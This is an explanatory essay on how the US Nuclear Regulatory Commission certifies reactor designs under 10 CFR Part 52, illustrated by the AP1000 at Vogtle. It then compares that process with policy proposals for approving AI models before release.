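# NRC reactor design certification (10 CFR Part 52) as a model for certifying AI

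## How the NRC approves a reactor design once

Standard design certification is a procedure by which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear power plants, approves a reactor design apart from any site or owner. The NRC issues the approval as a federal regulation. When a company later applies for a license to build the reactor, it cites that regulation, and the NRC treats the safety of the design as settled. The agency set up the procedure in 1989 in Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 52). People drafting rules for artificial intelligence face a similar choice between having a regulator approve a model once and having it review every deployment, each with its own users, tools, instructions and safeguards. The NRC introduced one-time design approval after long experience with something like case-by-case review.

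### Two licenses, with the hard questions last

The older route, 10 CFR Part 50, is still available and has two steps. The owner first applies for a construction permit. The NRC reviews the proposed site and a preliminary design, holds a public hearing and, if it approves the plans, allows building to start. Once the plant is complete, the owner applies for an operating license. The NRC rules only at this stage on the final design, the emergency plans and whether the builders followed the permit. It holds a second hearing if an affected person asks for one.

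The NRC would issue the construction permit on incomplete drawings, so engineers kept designing while crews poured concrete, and the agency kept adding requirements as the drawings changed. Nearly every American reactor ended up with its own design. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, described them as "custom-designed and custom-built", a finding quoted by Wald (1990) in *Nuclear Information and Resource Service v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an appeals court ruling on the later reform. These differences made the safety of each plant hard to verify, and lessons from one plant often did not apply to the next.

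The sequence also put the owner's money at risk. By the time of the second review, the owner had paid for a whole plant, but a safety question left open at the permit stage could still force a refit or a long delay with no revenue. According to the Federal Register notice of the NRC's 1989 rule, industry representatives had already complained to a congressional committee in 1954 that they would have to finish a plant "under a mere construction permit", with no assurance of ever getting a license to run it.

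### The rule of April 18, 1989, and the fight over hearings

After asking Congress for more than a decade to rewrite reactor licensing, the NRC concluded that existing law already let it make many of the changes itself. It published Part 52 on April 18, 1989. The new part introduced the early site permit, which approves a site for ten to twenty years before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. It also set out full procedures for standard design certification, which approves a reactor design independently of any particular site. Finally, it created the combined license, which combines a construction permit with a conditional operating license so that the main hearing comes before construction. The NRC hoped that utilities would apply for a combined license using an approved site and a certified design.

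In the Federal Register notice, the NRC ranked enhanced safety first among its purposes, ahead of settling design questions early. It pointed out that combined licenses alone would have been enough to settle those questions before construction. Standardization improves safety because plants can learn from each other's experience. If twenty plants have the same pumps and valves, a fault at one alerts the operators of the other nineteen. The agency did not try to quantify the gain, and it conceded that most of the effort would be wasted if it certified twenty designs and nobody ordered any of them.

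Commenters disagreed most about the hearing before operation. Part 50 let opponents contest the design of a finished plant, while Part 52 let them contest only whether the builders had met criteria fixed in the license years earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the NRC that a licensing proceeding without uncertainty was a sham. Another group, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, suggested that in a perfectly fair proceeding the chance of winning would be 50%. The NRC replied that an opponent who could argue the same design question twice, at even odds each time, would win at least once with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%.

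That is a good reply to someone who wants to reargue old evidence, but it doesn't address evidence that first appears after the early hearing. On this point the citizens' groups nearly won. A three-judge panel, in an opinion by Wald, accepted combined licenses but struck down the limits on the final hearing. The Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to find, before a plant operated, that it would comply with the Act, and to grant a hearing on request. Wald reasoned that new facts about the local geology, the surrounding population or the design itself might emerge during the years of construction, and that no earlier hearing could have considered them.

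In *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Sentelle, Wald and Buckley, 1992), the full court reheard the case and reversed that part of the ruling. The majority found nothing in the Act to stop the NRC from relying on its earlier findings. Anyone with new information could petition the agency to modify the license, and a court could review a refusal. Wald dissented, objecting that such a radical change should come from Congress. Congress made the change within months, when the Energy Policy Act of October 24, 1992 wrote the combined license into the statute. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* now limits the hearing before operation to whether the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its license. The NRC may let the plant run for an interim period during a hearing if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The objectors lost, but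 they had identified the weak point of any one-time approval, that it can't account for information that emerges later.

### From application to regulation

The eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications*, the current text in the government's online code of regulations, allows any person to apply for a certification. The applicant, in practice usually a reactor vendor, needs a nearly finished design but no customer or site. The application must let the NRC "reach a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design".

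The regulations require the design of an "essentially complete" plant. In 1989 the NRC defined this as every structure, system and component that can affect safe operation, except for elements that depend on the site, such as the intake for cooling water. The design may omit warehouses and sewage works. It must be detailed enough for a buyer to write specifications for purchasing and construction. The NRC's earlier proposal to Congress would have let it certify any major portion of a plant separately, and the Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council, an industry group, wanted to return to that policy. Many other commenters, including Westinghouse and the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted the NRC to certify only whole plants. The agency mostly sided with them, because operating experience had shown that equipment well away from the reactor could disrupt it. For the parts left out,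 the vendor supplies a conceptual design and the interface requirements that the eventual parts must meet.

A vendor must provide additional evidence from tests, analysis or experience if its reactor differs significantly from the water-cooled plants in service before April 1989, or relies on passive safety features (ones that work by gravity or natural circulation, for example). In 1989 the NRC thought it was very unlikely to certify such a design on analysis alone, and it expected to want a prototype for reactors cooled by something other than water.

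NRC staff then review the application against the agency's safety, environmental and security regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate body of experts, reports on the safety portions. Next, the NRC begins a rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and may hold a legislative-style hearing without trial procedures. Some commenters in 1989 wanted the NRC to license designs instead, partly because they believed a license would guarantee a formal, trial-like hearing. The agency preferred a rule because a design approval applies to any plant that uses the design. Because no one owns a rule, the vendor cannot sell or transfer the certification, though it keeps its patents and trade secrets.

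If the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, is satisfied, it issues the rule as an appendix to Part 52. The NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* lists seven such appendices, A to G. Appendix D is the rule for the AP1000, the Westinghouse design used at Plant Vogtle in Georgia.

### A site that does not exist yet

The danger from a reactor depends partly on its site. To certify a design without a specific site, the NRC has the vendor assume one. The eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* defines site parameters as the postulated physical, environmental and demographic features of an assumed site, and site characteristics as the actual features of a real one. A vendor might assume an earthquake of a given strength, a maximum wind speed and a particular weather pattern.

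The safety analysis depends on these assumptions. In one required calculation, the vendor supposes that the core has released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Using the expected leak rate and the assumed weather, the vendor must show that a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. If the air at the real site disperses a leak less well than the vendor assumed, the dose is higher and the certified result does not cover that site. Harsher assumptions allow a design to be used at more sites, but the extra strength they require raises the cost of every plant, including those at sites with little earthquake risk.

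An early site permit reverses the arrangement because it is based on a real site and postulated reactor features. An applicant for a combined license must show that the actual reactor and the actual site match.

### What stays settled, and for how long

Issue finality is the principle that a safety question settled in certification stays settled in later licensing, except on stated grounds. In 1989 there were two such grounds: the NRC could change a certification to bring it into compliance with the regulations in force when it was issued, or to assure adequate protection of the public. The current list in the eCFR has seven. The NRC may now also act to

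- reduce unnecessary regulatory burden while maintaining protection;
- supply design detail that the original rule left for later verification;
- correct material errors;
- increase safety, reliability or security substantially, at a cost the gain justifies;
- make the certified information more standard.

Each change to a certified design requires a new rulemaking with public comment, no matter who requests it, including the vendor. A change the NRC imposes by rulemaking applies to every plant that references the design, except those whose own modifications have made it irrelevant. Ordering a change to the certified design at only one plant is harder. The NRC must show that the change is needed to secure compliance with regulations or ensure adequate protection, and that special circumstances exist. It must also consider whether those circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making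 that plant different from the others.

The compliance ground covers only the regulations in effect when the NRC certified the design. Stricter rules written later do not apply to the design automatically; the NRC has to impose them on one of the other grounds.

The NRC first proposed that this protection last ten years, but settled on 15 in the 1989 rule so that more operating experience could accumulate before renewal. In July 2025 it raised the term to 40 years, with renewals of 10 to 40 years. A utility could therefore apply in 2065 to build a reactor certified in 2026, and the NRC would still judge its compliance against the 2026 regulations. The framework may change again. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from that summer.

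### Changing a certified design

Builders never follow a design exactly. Any difference between a plant and its certified design is a departure, and the approval it needs depends on the class of information it affects. For the AP1000, the classes work roughly as follows.

| Class | What it contains | Example | What the plant's owner needs before a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The principal design description, which the rule certifies | The thickness of a main concrete wall around the reactor | An exemption from the rule and a license amendment |
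| Tier 2* | Supporting detail that the NRC has marked as sensitive | The maximum burnup of a fuel rod, meaning how much energy the operator may draw from it | A license amendment |
| Tier 2 | The remaining supporting detail | The route of a minor pipe with no safety function | No prior approval, if the owner's evaluation shows that the change stays outside the other classes and passes set safety tests |

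Before granting an exemption, the NRC again considers whether the special circumstances outweigh the loss of standardization. If an applicant requests one during licensing, opponents may contest it at the hearing, so an applicant who departs from Tier 1 loses some of the finality that a certified design provides. Owners must also keep records of the departures they make without prior NRC approval, and the NRC can audit those records. Some Tier 2* restrictions expire after the plant first reaches full power.

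### Checking the plant against the paper

A contractor can build a certified design badly. Part 52 addresses this through inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each item consists of a design commitment, a way to check it, and the result that counts as success. For a concrete wall, the commitment might be a thickness, the check a measurement of the finished wall, and the criterion an allowed range. The vendor proposes ITAAC for the certified portion of the plant, and the combined license adds others, including some for emergency planning. Together they must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the owner has built the plant as licensed and will operate it that way.

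The owner carries out the checks while NRC staff inspect. Under the eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, the owner must notify the NRC at least 270 days before it plans to load fuel. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before loading, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to request a hearing. A request must make an initial showing that the plant has missed or will miss a specific acceptance criterion, and that the failure would undermine adequate protection of the public. The Commission must find that the plant meets the acceptance criteria before the owner can load fuel. The ITAAC then expire, except for any still being challenged in a hearing.

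A design certification does not approve a factory, so Part 52 has a separate manufacturing license, which authorizes a company to produce reactors without yet naming the sites where they will be installed. The application may reference a certified design, but the NRC also reviews the production process, including quality assurance in the factory. A manufacturing license also has a holder, which the NRC can inspect and penalize for breaching the license's terms. A reactor made under the license still needs further permission before anyone installs or runs it. The Federal Aviation Administration likewise approves an aircraft design separately from the factory that builds the aircraft.

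### One plant, from certified design to operation

Suppose a utility picks a certified design for a reactor beside a river in the Midwest. The NRC has already determined that the emergency cooling works, the containment is strong enough and the design meets the dose limit at an assumed site. The NRC still has to examine the river, the people living nearby and the utility itself.

The utility applies for an early site permit. After a hearing, the NRC approves the site, which settles questions about floods, earthquakes and population for a reactor within certain assumed limits. The utility does not yet have permission to build the plant.

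The utility then applies for a combined license, referencing the design certification and the site permit. The hearing covers the issues those approvals did not resolve, including whether the reactor fits the site, how the cooling water intake will work, whether the utility is competent to run a plant, and any remaining emergency planning issues. A local group that thinks the containment design is poor cannot challenge it at this hearing. It could have commented during the certification rulemaking, but that may have taken place a decade earlier, before anyone had proposed a plant on its river. If the utility wants a thinner containment wall than the certified one, it needs an exemption, which the group may contest.

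If the utility reroutes a minor pipe during construction, it can record the departure and continue. If a crew pours a main wall outside its allowed thickness, the utility must either correct the wall or stop and ask for an exemption and an amendment. It cannot decide for itself that the difference is harmless.

Six months before fuel loading, the NRC publishes its notice, and the group may then argue that a required test failed or never took place. If the group instead has a new survey showing a fault under the river, it cannot raise this at the final hearing, because the plant could meet every criterion in its license and still stand on the fault. The group has to petition the NRC to modify the license, and the agency must decide before fuel loading whether the survey calls for immediate action. The utility may load its fuel if the Commission finds the acceptance criteria met and the agency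 has not issued an order with immediate effect.

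## What happened to the certified designs

The NRC has certified seven reactor designs under Part 52. American utilities have built only one of them, the AP1000, and have finished two copies, Units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle.

| Appendix | Design and vendor | Certified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ABWR, General Electric | May 1997 | Four plants in Japan; a Texas project won a license in 2016 but did not build |
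| B | System 80+, ABB Combustion Engineering | May 1997 | No plant anywhere |
| C | AP600, Westinghouse | December 1999 | No plant anywhere |
| D | AP1000, Westinghouse | January 2006, amended December 2011 | Two units at Vogtle; owners abandoned two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina; also operating in China |
| E | ESBWR, GE Hitachi | October 2014 | Licenses for sites in Michigan and Virginia, but no plant |
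| F | APR1400, Korea Electric Power and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | May 2019 | Plants in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, none in the US |
| G | NuScale's 50-megawatt module | January 2023 | No plant anywhere |

Certification can make a reactor easier to license, but it doesn't create demand for one. Congress offered tax credits and loan guarantees for new reactors in 2005, and by September 2009 utilities had applied for combined licenses for 28 reactors at 18 sites, according to the NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013). Then shale gas made electricity cheap and demand for it stopped growing. Builders started four of the reactors and finished two.

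### Designs that outgrew their certificates

Larger related designs superseded three of the seven. Westinghouse found the AP600 too small to compete on price, so it scaled the design up into the AP1000 and went back to the NRC for another certification. The APR1400 took much of its design from the System 80+. NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, had moved on to a larger version of its reactor before the NRC certified the original.

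NuScale submitted its application at the end of 2016 for a plant with twelve small modules, each producing 50 megawatts. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing the application. NRC staff accepted it in March 2017 and finished their safety evaluation in August 2020. The rulemaking took until January 2023. The rule left three questions for later applicants to resolve, including whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact under certain flow oscillations.

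By then NuScale was selling a larger, 77-megawatt module, which it had announced in November 2020. Its main customer, a group of Utah utilities, had switched to a plant with six of these modules. In the same month that the NRC certified the smaller module, NuScale applied for a standard design approval for the larger one, which NRC staff issue without a rulemaking and which does not bind the Commission or its hearing boards. The utilities canceled their project in November 2023, and NuScale got the approval in May 2025. NuScale could reuse much of the earlier analysis for the larger module, so the money was not all wasted. Still, the first design took more than six years to go from application to rule, and NuScale changed its product within that time.

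### A certified design under amendment

The Vogtle project tested nearly all of the 1989 plan. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, applied for an early site permit in August 2006 and received it three years later. On March 31, 2008, it applied for a combined license that referenced both the permit and the AP1000 certification.

However, Westinghouse had applied in 2007 to amend the certified design, and the NRC reviewed the amendment alongside Southern's application. In October 2009 the NRC staff told Westinghouse that it had not shown that the new shield building, the outer structure protecting the containment, would withstand earthquakes and storms. Westinghouse had to revise the design and do more testing. The amendment became final on December 30, 2011. The NRC issued the Vogtle licenses on February 10, 2012, and the V.C. Summer licenses on March 30.

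Issue finality worked as intended. In its *Memorandum and Order* authorizing the Vogtle licenses, the NRC declared that issues resolved in the design certification or site permit proceedings were closed. Five environmental and community groups had raised three objections to the license application. A licensing board accepted one for hearing but ruled for Southern on it in May 2010 without a full trial.

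In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Critics of Part 52 had worried about this sort of late information. Opponents asked the NRC to suspend its licensing decisions and reopen the Vogtle case, but the board denied their motions to reopen as premature. The Commission approved the licenses by four votes to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that Southern would make the safety changes that followed from the accident. A month later the NRC ordered Vogtle's new units, along with the country's existing reactors, to prepare for a prolonged loss of power. The agency therefore acted on the new information through its own order, without reopening the hearing for opponents.

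### 222 approvals after the license

Southern now had a certified design, an approved site and a license to build. By August 2023, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the agency had completed another 222 licensing actions for the two units: 195 license amendment requests, 9 separate exemptions, and 18 approvals of alternatives to engineering codes. Of the amendment requests, 104 also needed an exemption from Tier 1.

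Many of these changes had little to do with safety. One required test called for nitrogen to pressurize a tank. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, so Southern wanted to use compressed air, which the NRC considered technically acceptable. But the certified criterion specified nitrogen, so Southern had to request both an amendment and an exemption. Other amendments covered edits to a bibliography, because the NRC had classed the entire document containing it as Tier 2*. The NRC staff now think the AP1000 certification put far too much in that class, and they eventually let Southern decide some of these changes itself under set criteria.

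The problem with the steel in the foundations was more serious. The reactor and the buildings around it stand on the basemat, a thick slab of reinforced concrete. In 2012 NRC inspectors looked at the reinforcing bars planned for the basemat and walls of Vogtle 3 and found that Southern had changed the design without prior approval. The new arrangement of bars did not comply with the concrete code assumed in the earthquake analysis, even though such a change looks small on a drawing. The bars are hard to inspect or move once crews have poured the concrete.

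Southern thought the certified design allowed the change. A Tier 2* note let builders use the design shown, "an equal design, or a better design" for key structural parts. Southern took this to cover design changes in general, while NRC staff thought it covered only minor differences in dimensions. They also disagreed about the word "typical" in a drawing's title. The NRC's *Post-Combined License Part 52 Implementation Self-Assessment Working Group Report* (2013) traced the violation to Southern's failure to follow the code, but found that nobody had clearly recorded what the note or the drawing title meant. Inspectors had to ask headquarters for a formal interpretation, which delayed enforcement.

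Much the same thing happened at V.C. Summer. Inspectors found a discrepancy in the basemat's reinforcing bars on September 12, 2012. The owner spent three months submitting material to show that the bars were acceptable, then said it would ask for an amendment instead, which the NRC approved. The staff classified the discrepancy as an apparent violation in February 2013. Builders at both sites poured their first basemats that March, about a year after the NRC issued the licenses.

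The NRC did have a way to keep crews working while it reviewed an amendment. A licensee could ask whether the agency objected to the change going ahead in the meantime. If it didn't, the licensee could build at its own risk, but had to restore the approved design if the amendment failed. The NRC had agreed to eleven such requests by May 2013.

### Fewer checks, and an easier second unit

The ITAAC, the checks on the finished plant, also had to be revised. Unit 3's license began with 875 of them. Southern used license amendments to delete duplicates and combine similar items, which brought the number down to 398. But some of the combined items were so large that Southern could not close them until near the end of construction, even when it had finished most of the work years earlier.

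The exact wording of the criteria also caused trouble. One criterion required a protective coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch measured 99.88, so Southern had to write a report justifying its use and the NRC had to review it. Another check required inspecting cable sheaths as installed, but workers could install those cables only after loading fuel, and the plant couldn't load fuel until it had passed every check. The NRC amended the license to remove the contradiction.

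The approval to load fuel, which had held up finished plants under the old system, came quickly. Southern reported all of Unit 3's checks complete on July 29, 2022, and the NRC made its finding five days later. For Unit 4, the finding came eight days after Southern's report.

Unit 4 also offers the best evidence that standardization saves work. NRC inspectors spent about 34,400 hours on direct inspection of Unit 3 and 19,100 on Unit 4, a drop of 44%, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), a slide presentation of the review's findings. The NRC staff attributed most of the drop to experience with Unit 3, and noted that crews on Unit 4 had to redo less work. But the two units had the same owner, site and contractors, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving would carry over to a different owner building the same design in another state.

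### What made Vogtle late

The US Energy Information Administration reports that Vogtle 3 and 4 were originally expected to cost $14 billion and to start commercial operation in 2016 and 2017. Georgia Power, the largest owner, later put the total at more than $30 billion. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on July 31, 2023 and Unit 4 on April 29, 2024, each about seven years late. V.C. Summer's owners had spent roughly $9 billion when they stopped work on July 31, 2017, four months after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy.

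NRC staff have repeatedly found that the licensing process was not to blame for delays. In their 2013 licensing review, they acknowledged that certification and license reviews had taken longer than expected, but found "no significant problems or impediments". They traced many of the delays to poor applications, and admitted that the agency had accepted some so deficient that it could not set a schedule for reviewing them. They also found that design changes during a review slowed it, and recommended that certification rulemakings wait until all design issues are resolved. The other 2013 review, covering the first year after licensing, reached a similar conclusion about construction oversight. In 2024, the staff concluded that NRC activities had not unnecessarily delayed construction at Vogtle.

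I would not lean too hard on that last finding.

The NRC was judging its own work, and it considered only *unnecessary* delay, so time lost to an amendment that the rules required would not count. The staff also pointed out they usually approved amendments by the date Southern requested, but Southern chose those dates knowing how long reviews took. The average review time grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, before managers set targets to shorten it.

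There is better evidence that design, supply and construction caused most of the problems. The owners of V.C. Summer hired the engineering firm Bechtel to assess their project. In early 2016, a decade after the first AP1000 certification, Bechtel reported that the detailed design was still unfinished, that crews often could not build what the drawings showed, and that the schedule had no firm basis. An "essentially complete" design had enough detail for the NRC to judge its safety, but a construction crew needs much more. Westinghouse's bankruptcy then forced a change of contractors at Vogtle, and the NRC had to repeat its quality assurance inspections.

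Builders began the first AP1000 in 2009 at Sanmen, in China's Zhejiang province, and planned to finish in 2013. It entered commercial operation in September 2018, after trouble with its coolant pumps and repeated design changes. American licensing cannot explain this delay of about five years, because a different regulator oversaw construction in China.

Vogtle's seven years can't be divided neatly between the causes. When a builder changed an unfinished design, the certification often made the change a licensing matter. With the reinforcing bars, for example, Southern departed from the code, the certified text was ambiguous, and the NRC took months to interpret it. The public record does not show how many days each of these delayed construction, or how many days the 195 amendments delayed it in total.

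### Writing Vogtle back into the design

The next buyer of an AP1000 would like to start from the design Southern built at Vogtle. In July 2026 the NRC agreed to let Westinghouse apply for renewal well before its certification expired (World Nuclear News, *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule*, 2026). The application would incorporate lessons from building and operating the plant. On October 14 the NRC announced that it had updated the design and renewed the certification through 2066. According to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026), future applicants would no longer need separate approval for changes the agency had already evaluated.

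The NRC withdrew the AP1000 certification renewal rule on December 4 after receiving an adverse comment on a companion proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026). The sequence fits a shortcut called a direct final rule. An agency issues such a rule alongside a matching proposal when it expects no controversy, and withdraws the rule if someone raises a significant objection. If so, the NRC can still answer the comment and complete the renewal through ordinary rulemaking. For now, the certified AP1000 is still the 2011 version, which does not include the lessons of Vogtle.

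The NRC is also revising its regulations more broadly. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the agency to undertake a "wholesale revision", POWER Magazine reported. The agency responded in July 2026 by proposing a rule on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes several provisions that bear on Vogtle's difficulties. Licensees would have more flexibility to make changes themselves. They could also change some analysis methods without the NRC review now required, if they had adopted an acceptable program for verifying those methods and assessing their uncertainty.

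The proposal would also remove "increased standardization" as a ground for changing a certified design. This would protect owners from having to alter a plant just to match the others. But it is in tension with the AP1000 renewal, which was meant to give future plants a common, updated starting point, and with the NRC's original argument that standardization improves safety. With only two AP1000s running in the United States, the drawback would be small at first and would grow as more are built.

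The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks NRC rulemakings, gave December 29 as the planned date for the final rule. In October, the agency finished a narrower rule that lets applicants use test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants who use such data must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety.

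## Proposals to approve AI models before release

The NRC certifies reactor designs, but a regulator certifying AI would first have to decide what to approve. It could approve a single model, such as one version of Anthropic's Claude, or a model family, meaning the versions and sizes that share a base model or training recipe. It could also approve the company and supervise everything the company develops. Or it could approve each deployment, so that a hospital summarizing patient records and a bank answering customers would need separate approvals even if both used the same model.

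The closest equivalent in AI to a reactor design is a model family, but none of the proposals discussed here would certify model families. The most detailed proposal would certify individual models and copies the way the US government approves aircraft. Certifying AI under a system like Part 52 would therefore extend ideas drawn mainly from agencies other than the NRC.

### What AI proposals take from nuclear regulation

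People often compare AI with nuclear technology, usually with weapons in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control the technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many of the works propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs around the world. Hatz calls the work on domestic regulation relatively new and cites only seven works in discussing it.

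Those seven mostly offer general lessons. One would require developers to show that their risks stay below set limits. Others call for a single outside body with clear authority to audit companies, or for early agreement on which incidents companies must report. Hatz names the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as possible blueprints for such a body but does not discuss certifying a design once for many users.

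*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US law would treat a requirement that developers get approval before training or releasing a model. It takes the idea of certification from the FAA, checks at each stage of development from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and accident prevention from the NRC. Reactor owners must build in features that prevent accidents, and AI developers would likewise have to isolate dangerous models from outside networks and stop anyone from copying them out.

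Mark and Scher describe two NRC approvals, a construction permit and an operating license, which belong to the older Part 50 process rather than Part 52. Mark and Scher draw more on nuclear law when they consider classifying dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with weapons data.

### A type certificate for a model

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most complete scheme, a form of approval regulation. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe.

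Salvador starts from type certification, the FAA's procedure for approving an aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and on tests to show that the design meets them. Most requirements come from standing regulations, such as the rule that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, including 32 for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. The manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. Once the FAA accepts the results, the manufacturer can sell any number of aircraft of that type, though it needs a separate approval for its factory.

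A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would decide whether to approve AI models before their release. It would regulate the models themselves, not the applications that other companies build on them.

Before training a model, a developer would report how much computing power it planned to use. It would need a training authorization to use more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. No model had reached that threshold when Salvador wrote. The application would describe the model and its data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data center. The agency could approve a data center in advance for models up to a certain level of risk, much as the NRC approves reactor sites in advance with early site permits.

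The developer would also have to predict the model's test scores at several points during training. The agency could stop training if the model scored higher than predicted, but a developer that set its predictions too high would pay for security it didn't need. The agency might order a pause, for example, if a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and its developer expected large further gains.

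During training, the agency would lead the writing of the certification basis while the developer drafted a test plan. Salvador wants requirements that existing or foreseeable tests can check, and wants them to be numerical where possible. Together, the requirements should cover every serious way the model could cause harm. They would vary with the planned release, so a model for trusted employees might face fewer bias checks than a public chatbot.

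After training, the developer would run the tests and argue that the results satisfied each requirement. The agency would get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model failed, the developer could change it or ask to release it more narrowly. Any further training would require repeating a large share of the tests, so a narrower release might take less work.

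If the agency approved a model, it would issue a deployment card listing the conditions under which the developer could release it. Any other release would be illegal. The scheme is therefore not purely a model certificate, since the agency would approve the model for certain kinds of deployment, such as a public website or internal use. It would not examine each customer, though. Approval to sell access to other businesses would presumably cover both a hospital and a bank, unless the card excluded one of them.

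The certificate would need no regular renewal, but the developer would have continuing duties after release. It would report incidents, admit inspectors and help the agency retest the model as people found new ways to draw out its abilities. If the developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) to fix a safety problem, it would have to notify the agency, which would repeat a sample of tests while the public went on using the model. The agency could also suspend or revoke the certificate. The developer would go through one full review, but would have much less assurance that the results would stand than issue finality gives a reactor vendor.

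Salvador grades twelve difficulties and rates five as "deep", meaning the scheme can't succeed without much more work on them. One is that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Two others concern the certification basis, because nobody knows how to list every requirement a safe model must meet or how to prove that a model meets them. The remaining two are that the computing threshold decays over time and that the scheme might slow American AI. Salvador cites nuclear energy as a warning about heavy regulation, but notes that people disagree about how much regulation contributed to that industry's decline.

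### Faster releases and slow rules

Several of the scheme's assumptions are out of date. Salvador expected each leading developer to release a new generation every one to two years, and the agency to handle only a few projects a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* followed in November. If the agency treated Fable 5.2 as a new model, the two full certifications would have been about five months apart. If it treated Fable 5.2 as a fine-tuned version of Fable 5, most of the review would have depended on a part of the scheme that Salvador only sketches.

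The scheme also took its threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required owners of large data centers to report their location and capacity. Salvador relied partly on those reports to detect secret training. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Mark and Scher doubt that an ordinary federal agency could keep up, even if it had good rules. Congress would first have to give the agency authority. Since the Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have expected Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. The agency would then have to write its standards and support them with evidence, or a court could strike them down as arbitrary.

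The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or sometimes 180 for complicated rules. The budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. Even with a 60-day comment period, these steps can take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments.

An agency also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to send companies a standard set of questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They expect an AI regulator to need a new approval each time it updates its safety requirements, and they want Congress to exempt it from all of these procedures. Agencies can already avoid some of these steps. For instance, they can skip public comment for good cause or for rules on military and foreign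 affairs.

These delays apply to writing rules, and approving a product under existing rules can be much quicker. The FAA, for example, certifies many aircraft under one body of regulations. But the NRC issues each design certification as a rule, so copying Part 52 exactly would require a rulemaking for every certified model unless Congress provided a shortcut. Delay could also create a constitutional problem. If courts treat AI output as protected speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to need prompt decisions, clear standards and access to the courts.

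### Regulating the company instead

Salvador chose computing power as the threshold because developers can estimate it before training and because it had tracked capability well. In September 2024, a month after *Certified Safe* appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use o1 to show the weakness of such thresholds. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training.

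The total computing used to train a model is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate that data. It would face similar decisions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Companies would have a reason to choose a counting method that kept them below the threshold.

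Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The United States already uses this approach, called entity-based regulation, in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change quickly. A regulator overseeing the whole company could address risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. It could also examine products that combine several models with other software, which might pose risks that a review of one model would miss.

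Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for which companies the rules should cover but don't specify what the rules should require. They say their approach is compatible with light or strict requirements, so it could include approval of each major model. Without it, the regulator would supervise the company continuously and never make a final finding that a model is safe.

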